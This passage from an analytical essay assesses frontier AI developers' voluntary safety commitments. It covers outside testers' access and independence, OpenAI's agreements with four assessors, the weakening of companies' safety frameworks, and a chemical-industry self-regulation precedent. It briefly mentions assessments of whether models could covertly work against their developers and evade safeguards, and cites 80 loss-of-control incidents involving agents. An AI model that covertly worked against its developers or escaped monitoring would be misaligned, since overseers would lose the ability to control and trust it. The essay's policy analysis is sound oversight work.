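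Ten of the 18 cells are marked "cannot tell". The members could settle most of them by publishing who tested each new model, for how long and with what access.

Even the three cells marked "met" don't show that the FMF's paper changed anything. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, more than two years before the paper appeared. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in February 2025. Seven months later, after the paper came out, the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly less time. A comparison of two models with different testers can't establish a trend, but it gives no sign that testers were getting more time.

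### What deeper checking requires

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give some idea of what it takes to check practice properly. Depending on the task, its four assessors can see versions of a model from during training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and they can question the engineers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

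| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

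Apollo can check records of flagged behaviour to see whether anyone intervened. The auditors who scored frameworks and system cards could not do this, since a reader of OpenAI's framework learns only that the company intends to intervene.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, described as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the next, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The two upper levels aren't feasible yet. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more auditing, but the distinction between the levels is useful whoever does the work.

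OpenAI's agreements seem to match the second level in depth but not in breadth. All four assessors study whether models behave as OpenAI intends. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction. None of the four announced tasks covers whether an outsider could use a model to make a pathogen, one of the dangers the FMF was set up to address.

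An outside check made just before a model's public release can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing a model only after it had been used broadly inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in began with models that OpenAI was testing internally. Apollo's access to some unreleased models should help with this.

Outside testers' independence is harder to arrange than their access. The Institute's reviewers thought that being paid by OpenAI and Google limited the testers' independence. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read rules out interfering with outsiders' findings, although OpenAI's later terms with Apollo partly do. A company that chooses its own auditor can also consult several and publish the most flattering opinion. If five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a fault, the chance that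 at least one misses it is 67%. Brundage and colleagues propose countering this with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

Government testers also depend on developers' cooperation, though not on their fees. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British testing bodies as voluntary.

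The White House accord may bring in more auditors, but it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, the two members outsiders know least about. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### How promises weaken

An audit of a company's promises goes out of date when the company rewrites them. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two frameworks that changed during their study, and noted a third change that came too late to affect their scores.

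| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Greatly speed up progress compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |
| xAI | Outside red teams will test safeguards | No such commitment |
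| Anthropic | Anthropic will pause, even alone, if it lacks adequate safeguards | No commitment to pause alone |

Small changes in wording can make it harder to check whether a developer has kept to its framework. Outsiders could have argued from Google's earlier text that a model had crossed the line if it made AI research progress 2.1 times as fast as in 2020–2024. The later text gives no figure. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, left them out.

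Neither Google nor xAI clearly explained these changes. They may have found the old wording impractical, or kept the same practices while describing them more loosely. Google also strengthened its framework elsewhere by adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. Without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a change fixes a problem or weakens a commitment.

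When Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The previous version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In version 3, Anthropic promised less restraint than before, but it also provided for more scrutiny through outside reviews of its risk reports.

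The Future of Life Institute's reviewers weren't persuaded, and one wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. It wants developers to keep such promises whatever their competitors do.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that has promised to stop even if its rivals don't is under great pressure to break that promise. If Anthropic would have broken its promise anyway, the new version is more honest.

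But rivals were also using the old promise to predict what Anthropic would do. In the earlier assurance example, a developer keeps its safeguard only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If a rival's confidence in Anthropic fell from 70% to 60%, that rival would drop its safeguard, even though its own costs hadn't changed. Anthropic may then find that its competitors are as careless as it feared, partly because of its own announcement.

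Clauses that let a company relax a safeguard when a rival drops it do less damage if they are hard to trigger and easy to reverse. The company could require public evidence that the rival had dropped the safeguard, set a minimum level of protection that it would always keep, and promise to restore its own safeguard as soon as the rival did. It could also ask an outside assessor to confirm the evidence before it relaxed anything, so that rumours about a competitor would not be enough.

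### A precedent from the chemical industry

Researchers have tested whether a voluntary code in the chemical industry changed companies' behaviour. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside checks and no real penalty for members that broke the codes.

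Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not their owners had joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members over several years, adjusting for size and type of business. They found that members improved more slowly, and concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

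Their method shows a limit of the White House audit, which found that the FMF's members scored far higher than other companies but compared them at only one moment. If members of a programme went from 70% to 75% while outsiders went from 40% to 55%, the members would still score much higher, even though the outsiders had improved three times as much. To credit the FMF with an effect, someone would have to score the same companies before and after they joined and compare their progress with that of similar companies that hadn't joined.

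The finding about Responsible Care doesn't apply directly to AI. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, so a company that lagged behind could go unnoticed more easily than it could among six companies. The FMF also asks more of companies before they join. But like the chemical association, it has no published penalties, and its members compete in a faster-moving industry.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a later and more encouraging study of the same programme, found that participating companies' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants. One possible reason is that an accident damages the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, we should expect AI developers to follow voluntary advice on jailbreaks and stolen models, which hurt them directly, more faithfully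 than advice on risks that fall on everyone else.

The biggest obstacle to repeating King and Lenox's study for AI is that the industry has no equivalent of the toxic release reports. Some figures are beginning to appear. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No one can say whether 80 is a lot, because no other developer has had to produce a comparable count. Mandatory incident reports with common definitions would provide comparable counts, but researchers would also need to know how closely each company monitors its agents. A developer that monitors all its agents and reports 80 incidents may be safer than one that monitors a tenth of them and reports 20.
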